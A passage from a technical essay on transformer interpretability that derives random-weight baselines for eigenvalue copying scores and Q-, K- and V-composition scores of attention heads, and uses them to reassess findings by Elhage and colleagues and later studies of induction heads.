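The factor 1.5 assumes that d_model is much larger than d_head. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the eigenvalue density without this assumption. For a product of two matrices it still fills a disc, but more densely towards the centre. With ρ = d_model/d_head and r measured in disc radii, the density at distance r is that of an even disc multiplied by

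ρ / √((ρ − 1)² + 4ρr²).

For GPT-2 small, where ρ = 12, the density is 9 per cent above the uniform value at the centre and 8 per cent below it at the edge. Burda and colleagues checked the formula against 100,000 simulated products of 100 × 200 and 200 × 100 matrices, and it matched except for blurring at the edge of the disc. They derived it for very large complex matrices, but they expect it to hold for other matrices with independent entries.

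With more eigenvalues near the centre, the average absolute value falls. The trace still has a standard deviation of one disc radius, so the spread of the score rises (own calculation from the density):

| d_model/d_head | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| very large | 1.50/d_head |
| 12 | 1.53/d_head |
| 4 | 1.58/d_head |
| 2 | 1.68/d_head |
| 1 | 2.00/d_head |

For GPT-2 small, the correction increases the spread from 0.023 to 0.024. It would matter only in a model whose heads are nearly as wide as the residual stream, such as a toy model with one head per layer.

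Orthogonal initialisation changes even less. If W_V has orthonormal rows and W_O has orthonormal columns, both in random directions, their product is a 64 × 64 block of a random 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix. *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles II* (2023) covers such blocks in its survey. The known density for these blocks gives a spread of about 1.48/d_head (own calculation).

Products with more factors have wider null distributions. An important example is the K-composition term, W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where W_Q and W_K come from a later head and W_O and W_V from an earlier one. This product of the later head's QK matrix and the earlier head's OV matrix describes how the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. Elhage and colleagues apply their eigenvalue score to such terms when they study induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what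 followed.

Moving W_Q^T to the other end gives (W_K W_O)(W_V W_Q^T), which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Each bracket is a 64 × 64 matrix and close to Ginibre. For a product of two square Ginibre matrices, a fraction r/R of the eigenvalues lies within distance r of zero, according to the formula of Burda and colleagues. The average absolute value is then R/2, and the trace again has standard deviation R. The score therefore has a standard deviation of 2/d_head, or 0.031 for heads of size 64, rising to 0.032 with d_model = 768 (own calculations).

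The product also has more real eigenvalues than a single Ginibre matrix. Simm (2017) proved in *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* that a product of m Gaussian n × n matrices has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues, which is 9.0 for two 64 × 64 matrices. These are concentrated near zero, whereas the real eigenvalues of a single Ginibre matrix are evenly spread.

The distribution widens with the number of narrow points in the product, where it passes through only d_head dimensions. With k narrow points, and every other dimension much larger, the spread is (1 + k/2)/d_head (own calculation). The OV matrix has one narrow point and the K-composition term has two. The full OV circuit also has only one, because the embeddings pass through 768 and 50,257 dimensions. At random initialisation, the full circuit's score has a standard deviation of 1.55/64, or 0.024, almost the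 same as for W_OV alone. This explains why Elhage and colleagues saw a Ginibre-like spectrum for a product of four matrices.

### Trained embeddings

To find out what training did to a head, an analyst would usually randomise only the head and leave the embeddings unchanged. The scores still average zero, but their spread can change a great deal.

Let C = W_E W_U, a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 small. The score is computed from the eigenvalues of W_V C W_O. The singular value decomposition describes C as a map from perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, with a singular value for how much each input direction is stretched. Rotating a Gaussian W_V or W_O doesn't change its distribution, so the distribution of the score depends only on the singular values of C (own calculation, as are the rest of the figures for trained embeddings).

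GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but this doesn't raise the scores of random heads. That is slightly surprising, because it makes W_U the transpose of W_E, so C by itself has no negative eigenvalues. However, a random head scrambles the relation between what it reads and what it writes, so C's tendency to map directions to themselves is lost.

If all the singular values of C are equal, C only rotates and rescales the space, and the score has the same distribution as for W_V W_O, with a standard deviation of 0.024. At the other extreme, where C has only one nonzero singular value, W_V C W_O has rank one and so at most one nonzero eigenvalue λ. The score is then λ/|λ|, so a random head would be equally likely to score +1, like a perfect copier, or −1, like a perfect suppressor.

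Real embeddings lie somewhere between, and the spread depends heavily on how they are uneven. Suppose first that C has q equal singular values and the rest are zero. For q = 77, a tenth of the dimensions, the spread is 0.029. It becomes large only when q is well below d_head, because q then limits the rank of the product more than d_head does. For q = 10, the spread is about 0.15. Elhage and colleagues observed that embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, but this is not a problem by itself as long as that fraction is more than 64 dimensions.

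Now suppose that one direction dominates while the other 767 remain, all with equal singular values. The dominant direction produces one large eigenvalue with a random sign, and the other 63 still fill a disc. If τ² is the dominant squared singular value divided by the sum of the others, the score is roughly

(τg + h) / (τ|g| + 42),

where g and h are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and 42 is the sum of the absolute values over the disc in units of its radius. The large eigenvalue has to outweigh that 42 before it controls the score.

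| Share of the squared singular values of C in the top direction | Approximate standard deviation of the score, d_head = 64 |
|---|---|
| 1/768 (all equal) | 0.024 |
| 50 per cent | 0.03 |
| 90 per cent | 0.07 |
| 99 per cent | 0.2 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.4 |
| 100 per cent | 1 |

A share of 99 per cent is plausible because C multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, which exaggerates any unevenness in them. In a model that uses one matrix for both, the singular values of C are the squares of those of W_E. If the top direction of W_E accounts for 30 per cent of the sum of its squared singular values and the other 767 share the rest equally, the top direction of C accounts for 99.3 per cent of the corresponding sum for C. The spread is then about 0.2, eight times the figure for W_OV.

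A direction like this would arise if all token embeddings had a large component in common. In a model with shared embeddings, subtracting the mean from each column of the full OV circuit removes that component from C, which could make the null distribution narrow instead of very wide. Folding layer normalisation weights into the embeddings also changes the singular values of C.

One can simulate the null distribution for a specific model instead of relying on the table. C needs computing only once. Each random head then requires two matrix multiplications and the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix, so a thousand draws should take seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer. Percentiles of the simulated scores are a better guide than their standard deviation, because a distribution widened in this way is no longer normal and, in the extreme case, concentrates near +1 and −1.

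The symmetry argument gives a cruder check that needs no simulation. Whatever the embeddings are, each independent random head is equally likely to have a positive or negative score. In the one-layer model where 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, at least 10 scores were positive. Twelve independent random heads would produce that many positive scores only 1.9 per cent of the time, so they would not easily explain the result even with the worst possible embeddings.

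### Which scores the baseline decides

For the OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small, a copying score of 0.6 is about 25 standard deviations from zero, so ruling out chance doesn't require a careful null distribution. The baseline matters for much smaller scores. About one random head in 28 has a score at least 0.05 from zero, but fewer than one in 30,000 has a score at least 0.1 from zero (own calculations, using the normal approximation). A score of 0.05 is therefore compatible with random weights, but 0.1 is not, even though it looks negligible on a scale from −1 to 1.

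With small heads, even fairly large scores can be due to chance. For the head of size 4 in Adhikari's tiny transformer, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.38, though the approximation is rough for so few eigenvalues. His score of −0.06 is for a QK circuit, to which the same argument applies, and it is unremarkable. He reports −0.65 for another QK circuit. For a head of size 4, that would be less than two standard deviations from zero, so it would be weak evidence against chance.

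Scores on the full OV circuit need the most care, because the significance of a given score can vary greatly between models. A score of 0.35 is about 15 standard deviations from zero if the singular values of C are nearly equal, but less than two if one of them accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of their squares. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the score or the size of the head. Comparing it with the score for W_OV alone helps a little, since the embeddings can't widen the distribution of that score. Uneven singular values in the head's own matrices still can, and whether a baseline should preserve that unevenness depends on the choice of random model.

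A score can exceed the random baseline and still be small in practice. A head with a score of 0.1 almost certainly differs from random weights, but if all its eigenvalues are real, the positive ones make up 55 per cent of the total absolute value and the negative ones 45 per cent. Calling such a head a copying head would be misleading.

A head with a score near zero isn't necessarily random. Suppose a head copies 32 directions of the residual stream and reverses 32 others with equal strength. Its score is exactly zero, in the middle of the null distribution, but all 64 of its eigenvalues are real, whereas a Ginibre matrix of that size would have about seven real eigenvalues.

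## Composition scores between two heads

A copying score describes a single head. In a transformer with two or more layers, a head can also use what heads in earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Heads in the same layer all receive the same input, so composition only occurs between heads in different layers.

### Queries, keys and values

The earlier head's output can enter the later head through W_Q, W_K or W_V. These routes are called Q-, K- and V-composition.

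Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. Let o_i be the vector that the earlier head added at position i, and x_i everything else in the stream there. Before the division by 8, the later head's attention score between positions i and j is

(x_i + o_i)^T W_QK (x_j + o_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + o_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK o_j + o_i^T W_QK o_j.

The first term does not involve the earlier head. In the second term, Q-composition, the earlier head's output helps form the query, and in the third, K-composition, it helps form the key. In the fourth term it helps form both, which no score for a single route measures.

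V-composition changes what the later head moves. When that head attends to position j, it adds both W_OV x_j and W_OV o_j to the stream. The two heads then act like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information forward two positions. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often see previous-token heads but no heads that attend two tokens back.

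With the label 1 for the earlier head, 2 for the later one and ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm, the three composition scores are

Q-composition = ‖W_QK,2^T W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

K-composition = ‖W_QK,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

V-composition = ‖W_OV,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_OV,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖).

The first formula has a transpose because queries enter the QK matrix from the left. K-composition concerns the keys, but its formula uses the whole QK matrix because a score computed from W_K alone would depend on how a head's weights are split between W_Q and W_K, which is arbitrary.

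Dividing by the norms makes the score independent of the scale of either head's matrix. If the earlier head's OV matrix were 100 times smaller, the score would be the same, although the head would add 100 times less to the residual stream.

### The score as an average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures (own calculation). Let M be the later head's matrix in any of the three formulas, and B the earlier head's OV matrix. They can be written as

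M = Σ_i σ_i a_i r_i^T and B = Σ_j τ_j w_j b_j^T,

where σ_i and τ_j are singular values and all the vectors have length 1. The r_i are perpendicular directions that the later head reads, and the w_j are perpendicular directions that the earlier head writes. The product is

MB = Σ_i Σ_j σ_i τ_j (r_i · w_j) a_i b_j^T.

The matrices a_i b_j^T are perpendicular to one another as lists of entries, and each has norm 1. The squared norm of MB is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing it by ‖M‖²‖B‖² gives

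score² = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j cos²(r_i, w_j),

where p_i is σ_i² divided by the sum of all the σ², and q_j is the same for the τ. The weights p_i q_j add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is large when the directions that the later head reads most strongly lie close to those that the earlier head writes most strongly.

The vectors a_i and b_j no longer appear, so the score doesn't depend on what the earlier head reads or on what the later head does with it. The score also has no sign, because the cosines are squared, so a later head that attends towards the earlier head's output can have the same score as one that attends away from it.

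For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and both heads' matrices have rank 2. M has rows (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so the later head reads (1, 0, 0) with strength 3 and (0, 1, 0) with strength 1. B has rows (1.2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1.6, 0, 0), so the earlier head writes (0.6, 0, 0.8) with strength 2 and (0, 1, 0) with strength 1. The weights are p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2).

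| Direction read | Direction written | Weight | Squared cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.259 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to 0.279, so the score is 0.53. Direct multiplication gives the same result. MB has rows (3.6, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and dividing its norm, 3.74, by (√10 × √5) gives 0.53. The perfect match between the two weak directions contributes much less than the partial match between the two strong ones.

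If the earlier head wrote the same two directions with their strengths swapped, the score would fall to 0.38. The two heads would still read and write the same planes, so the score depends on more than the overlap of subspaces. The Projection Kernel, a later measure, ignores the strengths and measures only the overlap.

The maximum score also depends on the singular values. It occurs when the strongest direction the earlier head writes matches the strongest direction the later head reads, the second strongest matches the second strongest, and so on. In the example, this alignment would give √(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.86. For two heads that each have 64 equal singular values, the maximum is only √(1/64), or 0.125, even if the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier one writes. Random directions in 768 dimensions give a score of about 0.036. A raw score of 0.1 can therefore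 mean a very close connection, even though the scale runs to 1.

### The two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues used the three scores to look for composition in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Their models usually have 12 heads per layer, which would give 144 pairs of heads and 432 scores. They showed the scores in a diagram after subtracting the average for random matrices of the same shapes, so zero means chance level. They don't report how much the random scores varied around that average.

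The only substantial composition in the diagram was K-composition between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, which are induction heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Elhage and colleagues found no significant Q- or V-composition, and concluded that most of the heads work separately, like those of a one-layer model.

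K-composition explains how an induction head finds its target. Suppose the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. At "Dursley", the previous-token head writes information about "Mr" into the residual stream, and the induction head builds its key from this information. At the second "Mr", the induction head's query represents the current token, so it matches that key. The head therefore attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

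Elhage and colleagues also remarked that most heads had much less composition than random matrices, but they were describing the first version of the diagram, which contained an error. Scores below the random baseline are possible in principle, because a later head can read from directions that an earlier head avoids writing to, which brings the score towards zero.

### The error in the diagram

The error came from the software library that applied the eigenvalue shortcut to the Frobenius norm. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the trace and the eigenvalues, but generally not the norm. For K-composition, the intended numerator was

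‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖,

with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one. The library instead computed either ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖ or ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖. The same kind of error affected Q- and V-composition.

For example, if the heads have size 1, W_Q, W_K and W_V are single rows q, k and v, and W_O is a single column o. If all four have length 1, the intended norm is |k · o| and the library's norm is |k · o| × |v · q| (own calculation). The factor |k · o| measures how well the later head's key direction matches what the earlier head writes. The extra factor |v · q| compares the later head's query direction with the direction the earlier head reads.

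That factor is large for a previous-token head and an induction head because the previous-token head and the induction head's query must both read token identity for the two to match. Most other pairs have no reason to meet this second condition. Even if k and o matched perfectly, unrelated v and q in 768 dimensions would typically reduce the result to about 0.036. The faulty score therefore identified induction heads but missed most other composition.

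Elhage and colleagues explain the effect in nearly the same way. They describe the faulty score as how much of the induction head's query comes from the subspace that the previous-token head moved data into. In the product, however, W_Q^T is next to W_V, so the score compares the query directions with the subspace that the previous-token head takes data from (own calculation).

The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had observed something similar in other two-layer models, where such a head presumably lets induction heads match more than one preceding token. The error affected only this diagram, but they acknowledge that the model has more composition than they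 had thought.

The correction doesn't address the remark about scores below random. For random heads with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the library's norm is about √(64/768), or 0.29, times the intended norm (own calculation). This difference could by itself have put most pairs far below chance if the random average was computed with the intended norm, but not if it was computed with the same library. Elhage and colleagues don't say which they used, so the remark is weak evidence that trained heads compose less than random heads do.

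An efficient calculation of the correct norm is possible, because the squared Frobenius norm is itself a trace. For K-composition it equals the trace of

(W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_O)(W_V W_V^T)(W_K W_O)^T,

in which every bracket is a 64 × 64 matrix (own calculation).

### Composition measured by ablation

The evidence that V-composition matters little comes from an experiment as well as the diagram. Elhage and colleagues ran the model several times, holding the attention patterns fixed after the first run, as in their thought experiment. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so the loss reflected only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In the third run, they added the outputs saved in the second, which also allowed paths through one head. Each later run allowed paths through one more head than the run before.

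The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little in this model. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the test covers V-composition but does not show how much Q- and K-composition matter.

Adhikari ablated Q-, K- and V-composition separately in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on the same two-name task as his other models. For each ablation, he subtracted the first layer's output from the input to W_Q, W_K or W_V in the second layer. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for Q-composition, 93.33 per cent for V-composition and 26.67 per cent for K-composition. These drops correspond to 60, 56 and 16 of the 60 possible sequences (own calculation).

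He concludes that the model relies heavily on Q- and V-composition. The size of the effects warrants some caution, because a model picking one of the two names at random would be right half the time. An accuracy near zero suggests the subtraction did more than remove information, perhaps by giving the second head inputs unlike any it received in training.

Composition scores would be much less useful in this model. Its heads and its residual stream both have eight dimensions, so a head can read every direction. If either of the two matrices has eight equal singular values, the score is exactly √(1/8), or 0.35, whatever the other matrix is (own calculation). An ablation doesn't have this limitation, but it measures the effect only on the inputs used.

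### Composition scores during training

Composition scores can also show when a connection forms. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked K-composition while training a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages using a measure of the model's complexity. They plotted scores for two first-layer heads that became previous-token heads, two second-layer heads that became induction heads, and one other head from each layer for comparison.

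The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of the second stage, at about step 900. In the third and fourth stages, from step 6,500 to step 17,000, they continued to compose with the two previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fell. The characteristic attention pattern of induction heads appeared only in the fourth stage, after step 8,500.

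Hoogland and colleagues take this as a sign that the foundations of the induction circuit form before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But the early rise wasn't specific to the eventual circuit, since scores with other first-layer heads fell only later. They also report that some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token during the second stage, so attention patterns were already changing somewhat.

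The paper gives no random baseline for these scores. The residual stream in its model has 256 dimensions, so random directions would give a score of about 0.06 (own calculation). Without that level on the plot, readers can see which connections strengthened or weakened, but not whether the weakened ones ended above, at or below chance. A curve that starts at initialisation provides a rough baseline, because the initial weights are random. But it provides only one random value for each pair, which is little evidence of how far scores can vary by chance once training has made the singular values uneven.

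Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and found a second group of heads that seem to compose. They call these multigram heads because removing one mainly harms the prediction of common token sequences, with or without gaps. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in the second stage and rose again in the fourth. Composition between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall around the time of that rise.

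The scores of each first-layer multigram head with the different second-layer multigram heads rose and fell closely together, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence of a coordinated circuit. The 5 first-layer heads and 6 second-layer heads form 30 pairs, but the 30 curves are not independent evidence. All the scores of one first-layer head depend on the same written directions and the same weights q_j, so a change in that head alone can move six curves at once.

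Wang and colleagues compare these scores across pairs of heads and stages of training, but not with scores from random matrices. An experiment on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets gives stronger support for the circuit. They replaced the output of each first-layer multigram head with its average, only in the input to this second-layer head. By the end of training, this clearly increased the loss on nested brackets and had only a small effect on unnested ones.

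## How composition scores are distributed for random weights

Two heads with random weights have a composition score of about 1/√d_model, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small. The score is above zero because it adds up squared cosines, which are never negative, and even unrelated directions in a finite-dimensional space have some overlap. The copying score averages zero for random weights because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel.

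### The mean for Gaussian weights

Suppose the entries of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The choice of variance makes no difference, because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Each entry of the OV matrix W_O W_V is a sum of d_head uncorrelated products with variance 1, so its variance is d_head. The matrix has d_model² entries, so its expected squared norm is d_head × d_model². The QK matrix has the same expected squared norm.

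For K-composition, the numerator of the score is the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V. Each entry of this product is a sum over three inner dimensions, of sizes d_head, d_model and d_head, so it has variance d_head² × d_model. Multiplying by the number of entries gives an expected squared norm of d_head² × d_model³. The expected squared norm of the product, divided by those of the two matrices, is therefore

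(d_head² × d_model³) / (d_head × d_model²)² = 1/d_model

This baseline is my own calculation, as are all the figures below that don't come from a named source. The head size cancels, so random heads of size 32 and 128 have the same baseline in the same residual stream. Q- and V-composition also have this baseline, because their products have the same shapes.

The baseline depends on the width of the residual stream. One of the models Elhage and colleagues studied has 32 heads of size 128 and a width of 4,096, so its baseline is 0.016, less than half the baseline of 0.036 at width 768. Raw scores from models of different widths are therefore not comparable. A score of 0.05 is 3.2 times the baseline at width 4,096 and 1.4 times the baseline at width 768.

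### The same mean for any singular values

The calculation above divides one average by another, which is not quite the same as averaging the score, and it assumes Gaussian weights. A different argument avoids both. It starts from the earlier result that the squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the later head's read directions r_i and the earlier head's written directions w_j, with weights p_i q_j from the squared singular values.

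Suppose we keep both heads' singular values but rotate the earlier head's written directions uniformly at random. Each w_j is then equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d_model. The squared score is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so its mean is also exactly 1/d_model for any pair of matrices, trained or not. Gaussian heads are a special case, because rotating a Gaussian matrix does not change its distribution.

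In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that V-composition scores tend to be lower when the denominator, the product of the two matrix norms, is larger (rank correlation −0.39). They suggest that the score is sensitive to the size of the weights. But random rotations give the same mean squared score for matrices of any size, so size alone would not produce the trend. Yamagiwa and colleagues also report that OV norms grow with depth in this model, so the large denominators belong mostly to pairs of late heads, which may differ from other pairs in many ways.

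They also found that scores change substantially when one simplifies the weights in ways that leave the model's output the same. This preprocessing can change a trained head's singular values and directions. The random mean stays at 1/√d_model, but the spread around it may change.

### Effective rank and the spread

In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/d_model, so its square has variance 2/d_model². If both heads use only a small part of the stream, the cosines for different pairs of directions are nearly independent. The variance of the squared score is then about

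(2/d_model²) × Σ p_i² × Σ q_j².

The sum Σ p_i² is small when many directions share the weight and close to 1 when a single direction has nearly all of it. Its inverse is the effective rank,

k = 1/Σ p_i² = (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴.

A matrix with n equal singular values has effective rank n. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.2. A head of size 64 in which one singular value is seven times each of the other 63 has an effective rank of 5.1, even though its rank is 64.

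Dividing the variance by the squared mean, 1/d_model², gives the relative variance of the squared score:

relative variance ≈ 2/(k_1 k_2),

where k_1 and k_2 are the effective ranks of the two heads. Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative deviation, so the standard deviation of the score itself is about 1/√(2 k_1 k_2) of its mean.

The OV and QK matrices of Gaussian heads with the dimensions of GPT-2 small have an effective rank of about 55. It is a little below 64 because the singular values of a random product are not all equal. The score therefore varies by only about 1.2 per cent. The spread is much wider when the weight is concentrated in fewer directions:

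| Singular values of both heads | Effective rank | Standard deviation, as a percentage of 0.036 | Range containing 95 per cent of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 equal | 64 | 1.0 | 0.035 to 0.037 |
| those of Gaussian heads of size 64 | 55 | 1.2 | 0.035 to 0.037 |
| 10 equal | 10 | 7 | 0.031 to 0.041 |
| 5 equal | 5 | 14 | 0.026 to 0.046 |
| one seven times as large as the other 63 | 5.1 | 12 | 0.031 to 0.048 |
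| only one nonzero | 1 | 60 | 0.001 to 0.081 |

In the last row, the score is the absolute cosine between two random directions. Its distribution peaks at zero and has a long right tail. The mean score is 0.029 and the root-mean-square score is 0.036. About 68 per cent of random pairs score below 0.036.

The score distributions in the two rows with an effective rank of about 5 have similar standard deviations but different shapes. With five equal singular values, the squared score averages 25 equally weighted squared cosines. With one dominant singular value in each head, a single squared cosine has 19 per cent of the weight and thousands of small terms share the rest. The small terms average out and keep the score from falling far, while the dominant term occasionally makes it very high. The effective rank therefore predicts the standard deviation fairly well, but not the probability of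 an extreme score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues derived the first row's distribution in terms of the Projection Kernel, their measure of subspace overlap. For random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, they approximate the kernel's distribution as normal with mean 64²/768 and give a formula for its variance. If each head's 64 singular values are all equal, the squared composition score is the Projection Kernel divided by 64², and their formula gives the 1.0 per cent in the table.

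They advise caution in using their distribution for significance tests. They compared it with the overlaps between the trained weights of GPT-2 small, and even the closest type of pairing had a noticeably different spread. They would prefer a baseline based on the observed weight matrices. A random model that keeps each head's singular values is one such baseline, though it does not suit every question.

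Trained heads probably have lower effective ranks than Gaussian ones. For the five highest-scoring pairs of each composition type in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms p_i q_j cos²(r_i, w_j) by size. In many of these pairs, the largest 10 to 100 terms account for most of the squared score. For random heads with equal singular values, the largest 100 would account for about 17 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these pairs were the highest-scoring of thousands and a close match between two directions also concentrates the score in a few terms. But the 1.2 per cent spread of Gaussian heads still looks too narrow for at least some trained pairs.

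The distribution for a specific pair of heads is easy to simulate from their singular values alone. Each draw replaces the cosines with a 64 × 64 table of independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/d_model, squares them, and averages the squares with weights p_i q_j. This approximation slightly overstates the spread when the effective ranks are high, by about 8 per cent for Gaussian heads in GPT-2 small.

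### Why full-size random matrices vary too little

Simulating the baseline with two 768 × 768 Gaussian matrices, the same size as the QK and OV matrices, gives the correct mean but too little variation. The mean is correct because the rotation argument applies to these matrices too. Their score varies by only 0.09 per cent, about a thirteenth of the variation for Gaussian heads of size 64.

Composition scores vary less for full-size random matrices than for random heads because a full-size matrix reads or writes in every direction of the residual stream. The squared cosines between one written direction and a complete set of 768 perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the later matrix read all 768 equally strongly, the squared score would always be 1/768, whatever the earlier matrix wrote. A Gaussian matrix doesn't read all directions equally, but most of the resulting variation averages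 out. A head of size 64 misses 704 of the 768 dimensions, so how much of another head's output it reads depends much more on chance.

The approximation 2/(k_1 k_2) also fails here, because it assumes effective ranks far below d_model, and a full-size Gaussian matrix of width 768 has an effective rank of about 384. The exact relative variance under a random rotation is

2d² / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (1/k_1 − 1/d) × (1/k_2 − 1/d),

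with d = d_model. It becomes zero when either effective rank equals d. For two full-size Gaussian matrices, it gives half the standard deviation that the approximation would.

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average for random matrices, but they don't specify whether those matrices were products of random factors or full-size matrices. The choice doesn't affect the mean, but it would have mattered a great deal if they had also divided by the standard deviation.

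### Scores above and below the baseline

A score above the baseline means that the later head reads more strongly from the directions the earlier head writes to than from an average direction in the stream, and a score below it means that it reads from them less strongly.

Elhage and colleagues note that a head's dimension is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the residual stream's width, so heads can easily write to separate subspaces. Random heads have no tendency to do this. In GPT-2 small, a score of 0.025 would be 26 standard deviations below the mean for Gaussian heads, so if two heads spread their weight over most of their 64 dimensions, that score is strong evidence that they use largely separate subspaces. But about 1.4 per cent of random pairs score that low when each head has five equal nonzero singular values, and half do when each has only one.

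A majority of pairs scoring below 0.036 is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems. Uneven singular values skew the null distribution, so most random pairs can score below its mean. In the example with one dominant singular value, about two-thirds do, but few are more than 10 per cent below it.

An earlier head's scores with the heads of a later layer can also depend on one another. Suppose the later layer has 12 heads of size 64, each reading equally strongly from its own 64 dimensions, and together they cover all 768 dimensions of the stream. The squared scores of any earlier head with these 12 heads must average exactly 1/768. If 11 of them read nothing from the earlier head, the twelfth has a score of 0.125. In such a layer, low scores for most pairs and a high score for one would reflect specialisation rather than a general tendency to avoid composition.

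In GPT-2 small, trained heads seem to concentrate in some of the same directions instead of covering the stream evenly. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the score for pairs of the same type, such as the query directions of two heads or the output directions of two heads. The average was 0.05, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Information doesn't flow from one head's query to another's, so these scores don't measure connections. They suggest that heads tend to read from the same parts of the stream, or write to the same parts, although a minority of pairs with very high scores could also produce this average.

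When heads share directions like this, a high composition score between two of them may reflect a part of the residual stream that most heads use, rather than a connection that training formed between that particular pair.

### Subtracting, dividing and z-scores

Elhage and colleagues corrected scores for the baseline by subtracting the random mean. An analyst can also divide the score by that mean or compute a z-score, which is the difference from the mean in standard deviations. In a model of width 768, where the random mean is 0.036, a score of 0.054 becomes 0.018 after subtraction and 1.5 after division.

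The difference is zero at chance level, which makes it easy to read on a diagram, but it depends on the width of the model. At width 4,096, a pair that scores 1.5 times the baseline has a score of 0.023 and a difference of 0.008. The ratio is 1.5 in both models, so it is better for comparing them.

Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the average squared length of its output when the inputs favour no direction. The square of the ratio, d_model × score², therefore compares the later head's response to the earlier head's output for such inputs with its response to vectors of the same average squared length in random directions. For the invented pair it is 2.24, so the average squared length of the later head's response is 2.24 times as large for the earlier head's output as for the random vectors. Real activations do favour some directions, so the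 factor on actual text may differ.

The ratio doesn't correct for the highest score a pair of heads could reach. That maximum is 3.5 times the baseline for two heads with 64 equal singular values each, and 12.4 times for two heads with five each. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted composition scores for GPT-2 small on colour scales from 0 to 1 and found most of them close to 0 with little variation. The low maximum for heads that use their dimensions evenly may also explain this result.

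Neither the difference nor the ratio indicates whether a score could be due to chance. A z-score is meant to, but its value depends heavily on the random model:

| Random pair used for comparison | z-score of 0.054 | Random pairs that score at least 0.054 |
|---|---|---|
| two Gaussian 768 × 768 matrices | 540 | practically none |
| Gaussian heads of size 64 | 41 | practically none |
| heads with 5 equal singular values | 3.6 | 0.04 per cent |
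| heads with one singular value seven times as large as the other 63 | 4.0 | 0.6 per cent |
| heads with only one nonzero singular value | 1.2 | 13 per cent |

Depending on the random model, the same pair can be 540 standard deviations above chance or barely more than one. Even when the random models keep the singular values, comparing z-scores can mislead, because the comparison is only reliable if the distributions have roughly the same shape. The pair with a dominant singular value has a higher z-score than the pair with five equal ones, yet random pairs with a dominant singular value are about 16 times as likely to reach 0.054 as random pairs with five equal ones. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so if all its heads had a dominant singular value like this, about 60 pairs would score that high by chance for each type of composition.

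The share of simulated pairs that reach the observed score avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It shows how rarely chance produces such a score but not how far the score exceeds the baseline, so an analyst also needs the ratio. For example, a score of 0.038 for a pair of heads with evenly spread weights is more than four standard deviations above chance but only 5 per cent above the baseline, which is not a strong connection.

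### The baseline for the faulty 2021 score

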